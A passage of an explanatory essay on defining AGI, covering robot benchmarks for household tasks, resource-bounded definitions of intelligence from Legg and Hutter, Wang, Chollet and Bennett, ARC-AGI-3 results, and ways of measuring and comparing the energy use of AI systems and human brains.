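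The previous version, Gemini Robotics 2, had much lower results on household tasks. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives success rates of 92% for unscrewing a light bulb, 36% for screwing one in, 44% for tying a rubbish bag and 32% for a dustpan task. Gemini Robotics 2.5 improved on earlier success rates by 30% to 100%, depending on the task, but even doubling the dustpan rate would bring it to only 64%.

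Errors also add up over a long job. LADDER, a benchmark from Nvidia and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, tests sequences of actions such as clearing a table. The best models completed about a third of the sequences of eight to ten actions, according to Fakti.bg's *Technology giant NVIDIA and Bulgarian INSAIT have created a new platform*. If each action was equally likely to fail and one failure ruined the sequence, the models succeeded at 87% to 90% of individual actions. Making coffee takes at least ten actions. With a 96% chance of success at each of ten actions, a robot would finish about two pots in three, unless it noticed and corrected its mistakes, as people do.

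Robots' Last Exam comes closer to the coffee test, because models must complete whole jobs in simulated cafés, shops, warehouses, laboratories and offices. In the November 2026 results, none of the nine models controlling a simulated two-armed robot finished any of the 16 jobs, according to Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot*. The models also tried the jobs with grippers and a camera that could move freely, without the limits of a robot's joints. With this setup, Claude Fable 5.2 finished five jobs, Claude Opus 5.5 two and GPT-6.2 Astra one. Fable 5.2 also completed 46 of 80 short tasks that started from a prepared position.

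Fable 5.2 completed no jobs when it had to work within a robot's mechanical limits, but it completed five with free-moving grippers. Controlling the body was therefore a serious obstacle, but not the only one, since the model still failed at 11 jobs with the grippers.

### Hands, minds and fairness

One argument for including physical tasks is that the word "general" is misleading without them, unless the definition says it covers only desk work. Someone told that a machine can match people at most tasks would reasonably expect it to be able to wash dishes. Physical tasks make up much of what people do all day, including most of what they do for small children and the very old.

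Physical tasks also test kinds of thinking that desk work hardly requires, such as making quick decisions. A cook whose pan catches fire cannot stop and think for a minute. GPT-6 Astra can direct a robot arm to paint a picture or slice a cucumber, but it pauses for seconds at a time to consider its next movement, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. Such pauses matter little when writing an essay. The AgiBot cleaner's problem with the bin was arguably one of judgement too, since it could drive well but went the wrong way.

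However, a physical test may fail a capable mind because its hands, or its connection to them, are poor. Anthropic found in July 2026 that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise an already trained controller. In an experiment by Robocurve, which Laurente-Ticong also describes, GPT-6.2 Astra controlled robot arms that had to stand three bottles upright, and succeeded in five of ten attempts. The same model succeeded in all ten when it had software that let it adjust the speed of movement and send several commands at once, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4.

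The mix of tasks also affects which model ranks first. GPT-6 Astra briefly led the RoboDojo benchmark, ahead of models built specially for robots. It did very well on tasks that needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled with precise ones, such as putting tubes in a rack. The opposite was true of the specialised models. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* concludes that a different model might have come first if the benchmark had included a couple more precision tasks.

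Testers could deal with much of this by giving people the same robot as the model. Burnell and colleagues already recommend that the people in a comparison have the same tools as the AI system, and a robot is a tool. If a person operating the robot remotely can load the dishwasher and the model can't, the robot's hands are not the cause of the failure. If the person also fails, the test shows the limits of the hands and should not count against the model. Developers already have some of this evidence in the recordings of human operators they use to train robots. The designer of a set of everyday challenges, interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, had expected that inserting a key or spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force. The company Physical Intelligence did both with vision alone after a person had guided the robot through each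 task hundreds of times, which shows that the hands were good enough and the robot had lacked the skill.

That result also suggests that a test should score the finished job rather than the sense of touch. Some developers do use touch, and DeepMind trained Gemini Robotics 2.5 partly on 5,000 hours of tactile data, according to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026). But if one robot spreads the peanut butter by feel and another by sight, there is no reason for a test of capability to score them differently.

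Paralysed people are the most common counterexample to a physical requirement. Someone who can't move their arms can't make coffee in a stranger's home, but nobody doubts that they have general intelligence. Denying it to a machine for the same reason would be a double standard. This is a strong objection to treating physical skill as part of intelligence. It is weaker against a definition of AGI as a machine that can do what people typically do, because that definition describes the range of tasks the machine can do and implies nothing about any particular person's intelligence.

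Comparing current models to paralysed people also overstates the models' abilities. In 2012 the BrainGate research group described a woman, paralysed by a stroke almost 15 years earlier, who used a brain implant to steer a robot arm and drink coffee from a bottle. She had lacked a working connection to a limb, and she could use a limb once researchers provided that connection. Researchers have now given language models arms, hands and cameras, but the models still cannot load a dishwasher. Better control software will solve part of the problem, but it would be wrong to assume that the models, like her, lack only a connection to a body.

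Systems A and B have the same mind, yet if physical tasks are compulsory, A is not AGI and B might be. A's owner could turn it into AGI by buying a robot. This is absurd if AGI is a kind of mind, but ordinary if AGI is a kind of system, just as a lorry can't deliver anything without wheels. Burnell and colleagues, who test whole systems with their built-in tools, should find this easier to accept than Hendrycks and colleagues, who set out to measure the mind. Both could avoid the problem by grading the model on cognitive tasks and publishing a second grade for each robot it controls, which a buyer who wanted physical work done would need anyway.

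## Intelligence defined as adaptation with limited resources

The frameworks examined so far grade what a system can do and mostly ignore the resources it uses. Some AI researchers instead define intelligence as the ability to adapt, and most of them require a system to adapt with limited resources. They disagree about whether the limited resource should be time, experience or energy, and a system can use little of one but a lot of another.

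### A formula in which computation is free

The best-known mathematical definition sets no limit on resources. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the idea that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turn it into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, meaning anything that chooses its next action on the basis of what has happened so far. It could be a program or a person pushing buttons.
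- $\mu$ is an environment. It takes turns with the agent, sending an observation and a reward each time.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
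- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's universal intelligence, the weighted sum of its rewards.

An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 13 bits has a weight of 1/8,192. An agent therefore gains more from doing well in many simple environments than in a few complex ones. Deep Blue would score very low because it earned high rewards only at chess. The weighting follows Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the wide range of environments but rejects this weighting. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, since no program can compute $K$ for every environment.

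An agent's score under the formula doesn't depend on how much computing it does. The environment waits for each action, so an agent that needed a year and a power station to choose each move would score the same as one that chose identical moves instantly on a phone. The highest-scoring agent possible is AIXI, a theoretical design that no real machine could run, because it considers every environment in the set and every possible future before it acts. The formula does reward fast learning, because an agent that takes many turns to discover what earns rewards will usually have missed some.

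Legg and Hutter say that adding resource limits to the definition would be "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits are unavoidable, every agent has them and the definition doesn't need to mention them. If they are avoidable, and someone invents a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. Legg and Hutter also imagine a rat that can learn and solve problems as well as a human. People would not call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

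The rat is a good example of why efficiency and intelligence are different. Legg and Hutter still describe maximizing intelligence per unit of computation as a key goal of AI research, so in effect they would report efficiency alongside intelligence. The argument that limits are superfluous is weaker. All real agents have limits, but these limits differ, and two agents can reach the same score using very different amounts of resources.

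### Counting time or experience

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Pei Wang (2019) defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". He replies to Legg and Hutter that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit, stated or not. He adds that people don't usually consider it intelligent to check every possibility and pick the best, which is basically what AIXI does.

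Wang sets three conditions. The system must be finite, with roughly constant speed and memory. It must work in real time, meaning that new tasks can arrive at any moment and late answers lose value. It must also be open to tasks of any content, including ones it has no method for. He prefers "insufficient" to "limited" because a system with limited resources could manage by accepting only the tasks it can already do. A pocket calculator does this, and Wang considers its fixed ability the opposite of intelligence.

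The resource that matters most to Wang is time, and he does not mention energy. He also treats limited resources as a condition the system works under, rather than requiring it to use as little as possible. A data centre has finite resources, just as a battery-powered robot does, so System A, the data-centre model without a body, could meet his definition however much electricity it used. It would have difficulty with adaptation, which for Wang has to happen during the system's lifetime. A model like GPT-5, which scored zero for storing long-term memories, adapts within a conversation but then loses what it has learned.

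Wang judges adaptation by whether a system tries to adapt, even if it fails, because the future may differ from anything the system has experienced. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to his paper, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, as people do when they call an animal or a human expert intelligent. A definition of AGI must give success at least that large a role, because a machine that kept adapting but never succeeded at tasks would not match human abilities.

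Chollet counts experience. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can "buy" any amount of it with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He measures how efficiently a system acquires skills:

$$\text{intelligence} = \underset{\text{tasks}}{\text{average}}\left[\text{value} \times \text{skill} \times \text{expected}\left(\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}\right)\right]$$

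Value is how much people care about the task, and skill is the level the system has to reach. Priors are the part of the solution the system has before it starts. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1, is how far the final test differs from what the system has already encountered.

Suppose two systems always learn a card game to the same standard, with value and skill both set at 1 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. One has priors of 0.1 and needs experience of 0.4, so it scores 0.5/(0.1 + 0.4), or 1. The other has the same priors but needs experience of 0.9, so it scores 0.5/(0.1 + 0.9), or 0.5. A program that could already play the game would score poorly, because it would have almost nothing left to generalise.

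Bach's complaint that language models take in the whole internet is weaker under this formula, because Chollet counts only information relevant to the task. Reading millions of pages about something else barely lowers a model's score.

Chollet deliberately leaves computation, time, energy and risk out of his definition, and invites others to add them. Energy efficiency could cover the energy spent acquiring a skill, practising it or using it afterwards, and he thinks it matters especially for biological systems. He adds that efficient use of information often goes with efficient use of energy. This is plausible for an animal, which has to move about to gain experience, but a computer can process a single example for hours, using little information and a lot of energy.

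### Software, hardware and environment

Michael Timothy Bennett thinks that Chollet's definition and Legg and Hutter's share a more basic fault, which is that they treat intelligence as a property of software. In his 2025 survey, *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, he writes success as

$$f_3(f_2(f_1))$$

where $f_1$ is the software, $f_2$ is the hardware that turns it into behaviour, and $f_3$ is the environment, including the people who decide whether that behaviour succeeds. A different $f_2$ or $f_3$ can change the result, so a claim about $f_1$ alone is incomplete. For example, a chess program may beat a grandmaster on a fast computer and lose on time on a slow one.

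Bennett calls the belief in free-standing software minds "computational dualism". René Descartes thought the mind acted on the body through the pineal gland, and Bennett argues that AI researchers have replaced the gland with a machine that interprets programs.

His best evidence concerns Legg and Hutter's formula. The length of a program depends on the reference machine, the imaginary computer that runs it. An environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe on one reference machine might take only a few on another that has it almost built in, and the formula would then give it far more weight. Bennett's *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) cites a 2015 proof by Jan Leike and Hutter that AIXI is the most intelligent agent only if it uses the same reference machine as the formula. According to Bennett's survey, the right choice of machine can make any agent rank first.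 Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that the choice could change the ranking of agents, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent ones.

Bennett's objection is serious for anyone who treats their formula as an objective scale. It is less serious for ordinary claims about AI, because a reference machine is a mathematical standard of comparison, not a physical chip. A language model gives much the same answers on any chip that runs it correctly. The hardware affects its speed, its energy use and which sensors and motors it can control. Someone who names the hardware along with the model has mostly answered the objection.

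Bennett's own formal theory describes software, hardware and surroundings together. It begins with the possible states of the world and treats a fact as the set of states in which it is true. Any particular hardware can express only some facts, which make up its vocabulary. A task consists of inputs and their correct outputs, all expressed in that vocabulary. A policy is a rule that restricts the system's outputs, and it is correct if it allows all the correct outputs and no others.

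Usually several policies fit the examples a system has seen. If a robot has watched someone wash a dirty red cup and a dirty blue one, "wash dirty red or blue cups" and "wash dirty cups" both fit, but the second is less specific and also covers a dirty green one. Bennett calls the less specific policy "weaker" and recommends the weakest correct one. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024), another of his papers, sums this up by saying that explanations should be "no more specific than necessary". In his experiments with binary arithmetic, choosing the weakest policy rather than the simplest improved the rate of generalisation by 110% to 500%.

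Bennett's proof that the weakest policy is the best choice assumes that all tasks are equally likely. He defends this assumption by arguing that the environment does not favor any goal over another. But as Chollet points out in discussing a different theorem, the tasks that people or machines face are far from a random sample of all possible tasks.

In this theory, hardware affects intelligence by limiting the vocabulary. A robot whose camera cannot distinguish clean cups from dirty ones cannot follow "wash dirty cups", however good its software is. The upper limit on a system's intelligence therefore depends on the best combination of policy and vocabulary.

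### Comparing sets of tasks

In Bennett's survey, one whole system is more adaptable than another if it completes every task the other completes and at least one more. He counts a system as AGI if it adapts "at least as generally" as a human scientist. This "artificial scientist" would have to set priorities, plan and perform useful experiments, learn about cause and effect, and balance seeking knowledge against using it.

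The four imaginary systems show how the rule works. System B is System A's model controlling a robot over a network. System C is a household robot that is good at chores but poor at thinking through unfamiliar problems, and System D is a robot that matches skilled adults at both. C and D each have a 100-watt onboard computer. Suppose there are only four tasks and B's data centre uses too much energy for the fourth.

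| Task | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan an experiment | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Prove a very hard theorem | yes | yes | no | no |
| Wash the dishes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Wash the dishes on 0.2 kWh, including all computing | no | no | yes | yes |

B is more adaptable than A, because it does everything A does and also washes the dishes. D is more adaptable than C for a similar reason. The rule cannot rank any other pair. Between A and D, for example, only A can prove the theorem and only D can wash the dishes, so neither can do everything the other does. Counting tasks would produce a ranking, but it would depend on how finely someone divided the tasks.

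Without the energy-limited task, B would do everything that C and D do and more, so it would outrank both. With that task included, B can't be ranked against either. Bennett writes that his rule "encompasses both sample and energy efficiency", but it does so only if some of the tasks limit data or energy. If two systems complete exactly the same tasks and one uses a thousand times as much electricity, they rank as equal under the rule.

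Someone can always set an energy limit that only the more energy-efficient system meets, so Bennett could reply that a suitable task always exists. His rule would then hardly rank anything. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a person can complete countless tasks within energy limits that a data-centre model would exceed. If an AGI had to complete all of a scientist's tasks, including those, no data-centre model could qualify, even if it made every discovery the scientist could. Bennett gives no list of tasks, so his definition does not settle whether an AGI must be energy-efficient.

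He also doesn't specify which scientist, or whether "at least as generally" requires all of the scientist's tasks. If it does, the standard is stricter than that of the Levels of AGI framework, which requires "most" tasks. A biologist might fail it if compared with a physicist.

### Counting hardware without requiring a robot

Bennett's definition includes the body as well as energy, but the body need not be a robot. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, he describes embodiment as the "circuitry" through which thinking takes place, and his example is one specific computer. By this description, System A's data centre is already its body, and the definition requires a tester to count that hardware.

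The comparison with a scientist could still require physical abilities, because scientists perform experiments. In mathematics or computer science, a machine can run its experiments entirely on a computer. In chemistry it would need a laboratory, although it might direct human assistants or automated equipment instead of handling the materials itself. If the test allows such help, System A could pass without a robot body.

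Bennett thinks living bodies have an advantage. *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?* (2024) argues formally that they adapt more efficiently than computers because of how they delegate control. An animal adapts at many levels, down to individual cells, while in a typical computer the software changes and the chip beneath it stays the same. This difference is a reason to build hardware that can adapt, and Bennett mentions soft robots and self-organising networks of tiny particles as early examples. The argument is about how efficiently a system adapts, so it does not show that a machine with fixed chips could never match a scientist.

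### A test that counts actions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, defines AGI as a system that can learn every skill people can learn, as efficiently as they do. It has built a test around efficient learning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the test, a set of 135 puzzle games, 110 of them private, each played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and isn't told what counts as winning. It must work out the rules and the goal by trying things, then reach the goal, over a series of levels that build on one another. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar pictures, so players need only basic notions such as objects, shapes, gravity and the idea that some things pursue goals.

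The score depends on how many actions the player takes. For each completed level, the official scorer uses the following formula, as *VISTA* (2026) reports:

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

Here $a$ is the number of actions the AI took and $h$ is roughly the median number among people who completed the level the first time they played the game. If $h$ is 10, an AI that took 20 actions scores 25% and one that took 100 scores 1%. Unfinished levels score zero. Later levels count for more, and no game can score above 100%.

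The foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games. This means at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, so a typical person might well score below 100%.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. By July, a change of harness, the software that runs the model on the test, had made a large difference. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol improved when the harness kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations. GPT-6 Astra followed in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that its best score at any setting was 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model writes, and 99.9% with the one that preserves its reasoning. At maximum reasoning effort, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%.

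The higher score is the fairer comparison with people, who remember what they were thinking a moment ago. ARC Prize still believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness.

With its reasoning preserved, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games, and acknowledges that they did not.

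ARC Prize also warned from the start that a near-perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of life lacks, so a robot that learned them quickly might still be slow to learn to work in a new kitchen. Aguilera Briones adds that a definition tied closely to one class of puzzle may measure only aptitude for that class.

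The score is also not a full measure of intelligence by Chollet's formula, because it counts what a model does during the game but not what it learned beforehand, which the formula includes under priors. The foundation believes that developers' models had already seen a lot of data resembling its earlier puzzles. In one case, Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour code correctly although nobody had given it the code. In response, the foundation made the private games of ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones, which makes this kind of preparation harder but not impossible.

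### Will scaled-up models always struggle with novelty?

In a 2025 survey, Bennett claims that scaled-up models such as GPT-4 struggle with novelty "and always will", because novel situations by definition have few examples. Astra's results are strong evidence against this, at least for today's leading models. These models learned to play unfamiliar games, and Astra needed fewer actions than the people it was compared with.

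Bennett's inference that a model with few examples of a particular situation also has few examples of anything useful for handling it is weak. A model that has never seen a certain game may still have seen thousands of cases of someone exploring, forming a guess and testing it. Those cases can make it good at learning new games.

Bennett could reply that Astra is not the kind of system he meant. He was writing about pure approximation, in which a network learns to reproduce patterns in its training data, and he classified OpenAI's o3, an earlier model that reasons step by step, as a hybrid. This narrower claim has some support, since the foundation reported in March 2026 that the newest models still did poorly on the original ARC puzzles when they answered without reasoning first. But if every model that reasons is a hybrid, the claim no longer applies to the systems people are calling AGI.

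### Few actions can take a lot of energy

ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions that affect the game. A model can reason for an hour or run the same calculation a thousand times between key presses without losing points. The foundation chose actions as a single stand-in for several resources, including data, time, computing and risk. Actions are a reasonable stand-in for data and risk, since each one reveals something and may lose the player a life, but a poor one for computing or energy.

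Astra's 99.9% result on the semi-private set of 55 games cost $18,817, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize estimates that a person's brain uses 0.03 kWh in a 90-minute session of about nine games. At $0.20 per kWh, that is less than a tenth of a cent of electricity per game. The two figures are not directly comparable because Astra's price covers much more than electricity. But if electricity made up only 1% of the price, at the same rate, Astra would have used about 17 kWh per game, roughly 5,000 times as much as the brain.

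However, more thinking can lower the cost. With the standard harness, Astra cost $48,090 and scored 38.6% at medium effort, but cost $26,098 and scored 62.7% at maximum effort. Better decisions can reduce computation by shortening the game, so an efficient learner may use less energy than an inefficient one on the same hardware, but still far more than a person.

One version of the test, an offline competition, allows nine hours on a single graphics processor. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) contrasts it with the leading models' runs, which had no time limit. Under Bennett's rule, playing the games within the competition's limits is a different task from playing them without those limits, so Astra's scores are evidence only that it can do the second task.

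## Measuring energy efficiency and using it in a definition

A definition of AGI that included energy efficiency would need a way to measure it, and researchers have proposed several. Most start from a physical law that sets the minimum amount of energy needed for some kinds of computing.

### The physical minimum

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much heat:

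$$E_{\min} = k_B T \ln 2$$

Here $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and $T$ is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, the minimum energy to erase one bit is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule could erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whatever it was before, which is irreversible because the old value is lost. Swapping every 0 for a 1 and every 1 for a 0 is reversible, because a second swap restores the original, and it has no such minimum energy requirement.

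Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, is too low to distinguish one AI system from another. At that limit, the human brain's 20 watts could erase 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Today's AI hardware uses many orders of magnitude more energy than the limit, mostly because of how engineers build chips and move data between them.

### Watts per intelligence

Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, uses Landauer's limit to connect energy with ability. He scores a system on a list of tasks, gives each task a weight $w_i$, and adds up the weighted scores $s_i$. He then divides the system's power $P$ by this total:

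$$I = \sum_i w_i s_i \qquad\qquad \Phi = \frac{P}{I}$$

The result, $\Phi$, is the system's watts per intelligence, and a lower figure is better. Perrier derives a lower bound on $\Phi$ in four steps.

1. If the system performs $N$ irreversible operations, it must use at least $N k_B T \ln 2$ joules.
2. Real hardware uses more than the minimum by some factor $F$, so the energy is $F N k_B T \ln 2$.
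3. Dividing by the time taken, $\tau$, gives the power: $P = F N k_B T \ln 2 / \tau$.
4. Perrier assumes that intelligence is at most proportional to the number of irreversible operations, or $I \le \alpha N$ for some constant $\alpha$.

Dividing the power by the largest possible value of $I$ cancels $N$ and leaves

$$\Phi \ge \frac{F k_B T \ln 2}{\alpha \tau}$$

For a given time and temperature, engineers can therefore lower the bound only with less wasteful hardware (a smaller $F$) or with software that gets more intelligence out of each operation (a larger $\alpha$).

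The fourth step is the weak one. Perrier defends it by arguing that planning involves imagining several futures and then merging or overwriting them, which destroys information. Ordinary computers work this way, but a computer could in principle plan reversibly by keeping its intermediate results and later undoing the steps that produced them. Perrier acknowledges that it is unclear how far the assumption holds. He also gives no value for $\alpha$, so nobody can yet calculate the bound for a real system.

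The ratio can mislead because it uses power rather than energy. Suppose two machines get the same score and each uses one kilowatt-hour, but one takes an hour at 1,000 watts and the other takes ten hours at 100 watts. The slower machine appears ten times more efficient unless the tester averages both machines' power over the same ten hours.

### Bits per joule

Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, measure learning and acting separately, both in bits per joule.

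Their measure of learning, "thermodynamic epiplexity per joule", is the amount of new information about its surroundings that a system stores, divided by the energy it uses. If a robot finds out which of eight equally likely cupboards holds the cups, it gains three bits, because three yes-or-no answers can pick out one cupboard from eight. If the search took 600 joules, its efficiency was 0.005 bits per joule. A robot that already knew where the cups were would gain no new information by finding them.

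Takahashi and Hayashi measure acting by "empowerment per joule". Empowerment is the number of different outcomes a system can reliably bring about, converted into bits. A robot that can put a cup on any of four shelves has two bits of empowerment. They treat empowerment as a property of the body and its surroundings, so a robot with an excellent arm and a poor controller could still have high empowerment.

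Takahashi and Hayashi work through an example with two versions of Pythia, a small language model. The larger version predicts text better, which would let it compress a billion tokens (short chunks of text) into about 450 million fewer bits. Training it took an estimated 4.4 billion joules more, or about 1,200 kWh, so it saved roughly 0.1 bits per extra joule. But the billion tokens were an arbitrary choice, and two billion would have doubled the result. They accept that such figures are meaningful only when everyone uses the same conventions.

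The most important convention is the accounting boundary, the line around the system that determines which energy is counted. Takahashi and Hayashi prove that without a proper boundary, the number of bits per joule can be arbitrarily high. A system can copy information into blank memory reversibly and, if it works slowly enough, release almost no heat. But blanking the memory beforehand took energy, and if that happened outside the boundary, the total omits it.

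The same mistake is easy to make with System B, the data-centre model that controls a robot over a network. Someone who measured only the robot's battery would conclude that the system's computation used almost no energy. Takahashi and Hayashi recommend measuring energy across the widest practical boundary, including cooling, with separate figures for training, computing, sensing, communication, movement and idling.

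### People and AI models compared

A 20-watt brain uses 0.16 kWh in an eight-hour working day and about 3,500 kWh in twenty years. The whole body runs on about 100 watts, or 0.8 kWh in eight hours.

The best figure from a developer for AI's energy use comes from Google. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) metered the company's own machines and found that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), or 0.00024 kWh. Bahi (2026) gives estimates for other tasks in *TokWatt*, a database of 134 published figures, adjusted so that they all count the servers and the building's cooling but not training, idle machines or the manufacture of the hardware.

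| AI task | Energy | Time a 20-watt brain could run on it | Time a 100-watt body could run on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chatbot answer | 0.34 Wh | 1 minute | 12 seconds |
| Answer with long reasoning | 4.7 Wh | 14 minutes | 3 minutes |
| One task given to a coding agent | 150 Wh | 7.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| A developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 Wh | 4.5 days | 21.5 hours |

Whether a person or a model uses less energy on a task depends on how long the person would take. If someone needs ten minutes to write an answer that a chatbot produces for 0.34 Wh, the person's brain uses about 3.3 Wh, ten times as much. Perrier is right that brains use orders of magnitude less power than AI models of comparable intelligence, but a model may need that power for only a few seconds, and many users share its hardware.

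The figures for agents, which work through many steps on their own, are much less certain than those for chatbots. Five independent estimates for a standard chatbot answer lie between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh, but Bahi's agent figures come from the logs of only two people. One of them, Zeke Hausfather, describes eight weeks of his work with the coding agent Claude Code in The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*. His 1,138 prompts set off more than 14,000 calls to the model, which processed 3.2 billion tokens. About 96% of those tokens came from the agent re-reading its earlier work. Hausfather knew the exact number of tokens but estimated the energy per token, so his total of 170 kWh could be as low as 70 or as high as 330.

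Hausfather's median session used about 600 Wh. The other user, Couch (2026), estimated his at 41 Wh in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*. Much of the gap is because Hausfather's sessions typically involved over a hundred model calls and Couch's only 24.

Metering the machine itself avoids having to estimate its energy use. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) reports on agents that attempted engineering problems on a small local device. Twelve attempts used between 42 and 102 Wh each, at an average power of 25 to 34 watts. That is close to the power a human brain uses, and it would leave a 100-watt robot such as System D most of its power for moving. However, the agents were attempting specialised simulation tasks, so the results do not show that general intelligence can run on 34 watts.

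*AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes that an AI system needs about 10 million tokens to do the equivalent of eight hours of human work. At Hausfather's average of 53 Wh per million tokens, that is roughly 0.5 kWh, which is more than a human brain uses in a working day but less than the whole body uses. The post originally assumed 140 million tokens, which would have required over 7 kWh at the same rate.

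### How the boundary changes the result

Google's 0.24 Wh falls to 0.10 Wh under a narrower method that counts only the active AI chips in heavily used machines at efficient data centres. Active AI chips account for 58% of the 0.24 Wh. Idle machines, which Google keeps ready for sudden demand, account for 10%, and ordinary processors, memory and cooling make up the rest. Cooling and other building overheads add about 9% to the energy Google's machines use, while Bahi's sources assume 27% for the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

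Neither of Google's figures includes training. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that a free chatbot's answer uses about 0.6 Wh when a share of the model's development is included. That share is small because many people use the same model, but the total is large. The final training run for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year, and companies use many times more computing for experiments and abandoned models than for final runs. Takahashi and Hayashi estimate that training the larger Pythia model used about 2,000 kWh, less than a brain uses in twenty years, but Pythia is far less capable than Grok 4 or a twenty-year-old.

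OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in February 2026 that people need training too, and that this takes about twenty years of life and all the food eaten in that time, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026). He is right that a comparison should treat people and AI systems alike, but the energy figure for a person depends heavily on what is counted.

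| Energy counted for a person | kWh per working day |
|---|---|
| Brain, during eight hours of work | 0.16 |
| Whole body, during eight hours of work | 0.8 |
| Whole body, day and night | 2.4 |
| Whole body, day and night, plus a share of a twenty-year upbringing | 4.3 |

The last row divides the 17,500 kWh that a 100-watt body uses in twenty years by the 9,000 working days in a career. Counting the energy a person uses at night is equivalent to counting the energy used by Google's idle machines.

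A developer's day with coding agents uses 2.15 kWh, which is 13 times as much energy as the developer's brain uses at work but half the figure in the last row. A comparison that includes the upbringing must also include the model's training, which is not part of the 2.15 kWh. Models also learn from text that people wrote, so a thorough version of Altman's argument would count part of the energy used in those people's upbringing as the model's.

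### Why a ratio cannot define AGI

Suppose a brain uses 20 watts and scores 0.8 out of 1 on a broad set of tasks. Its watts per intelligence is 20/0.8, or 25. A pocket calculator uses 0.001 watts and scores 0.001, because it can only do arithmetic. Its ratio is 0.001/0.001, or 1, so by this measure it is 25 times as efficient as the brain.

Perrier presents the ratio as a measure of efficiency, not a test for AGI, and notes that specialised systems can get better ratios by giving up flexibility. *Watts-per-Intelligence Part II* (Perrier, 2026) compares the energy use of systems with equal intelligence scores, which excludes the calculator.

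A definition of AGI can exclude a calculator by requiring a minimum level of ability before considering energy use. With a minimum of 0.7, the brain qualifies but the calculator does not, however little power it uses. The minimum should apply to each important ability, not to their average.

A minimum also deals with systems that fail at everything. *Energy per Successful Goal* (2026) recommends dividing an AI agent's energy by the number of goals it achieves rather than the number it attempts. In its tests, Mistral Small 24B finished every job but got only 76% right, so its energy per success was about a third higher than its energy per finished job. Energy per success is undefined for a system that never succeeds, because it would require dividing by zero.

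*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (Djordjevic, 2026) defines efficiency as the useful information a system gains per joule while it learns. A trained model that has stopped learning gains no information, so its efficiency is zero, even if it can do every job a person can. Djordjevic therefore keeps efficiency separate from capability, which he measures by how often a system succeeds across a range of environments.

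### A scale that counts the cost of improvement

The astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilisations by how much energy they could use. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) also uses ranked levels, but without the emphasis on energy. The levels run from AAI-0, a fixed script, to AAI-4, "Full AGI", and the paper also discusses superintelligence beyond them.

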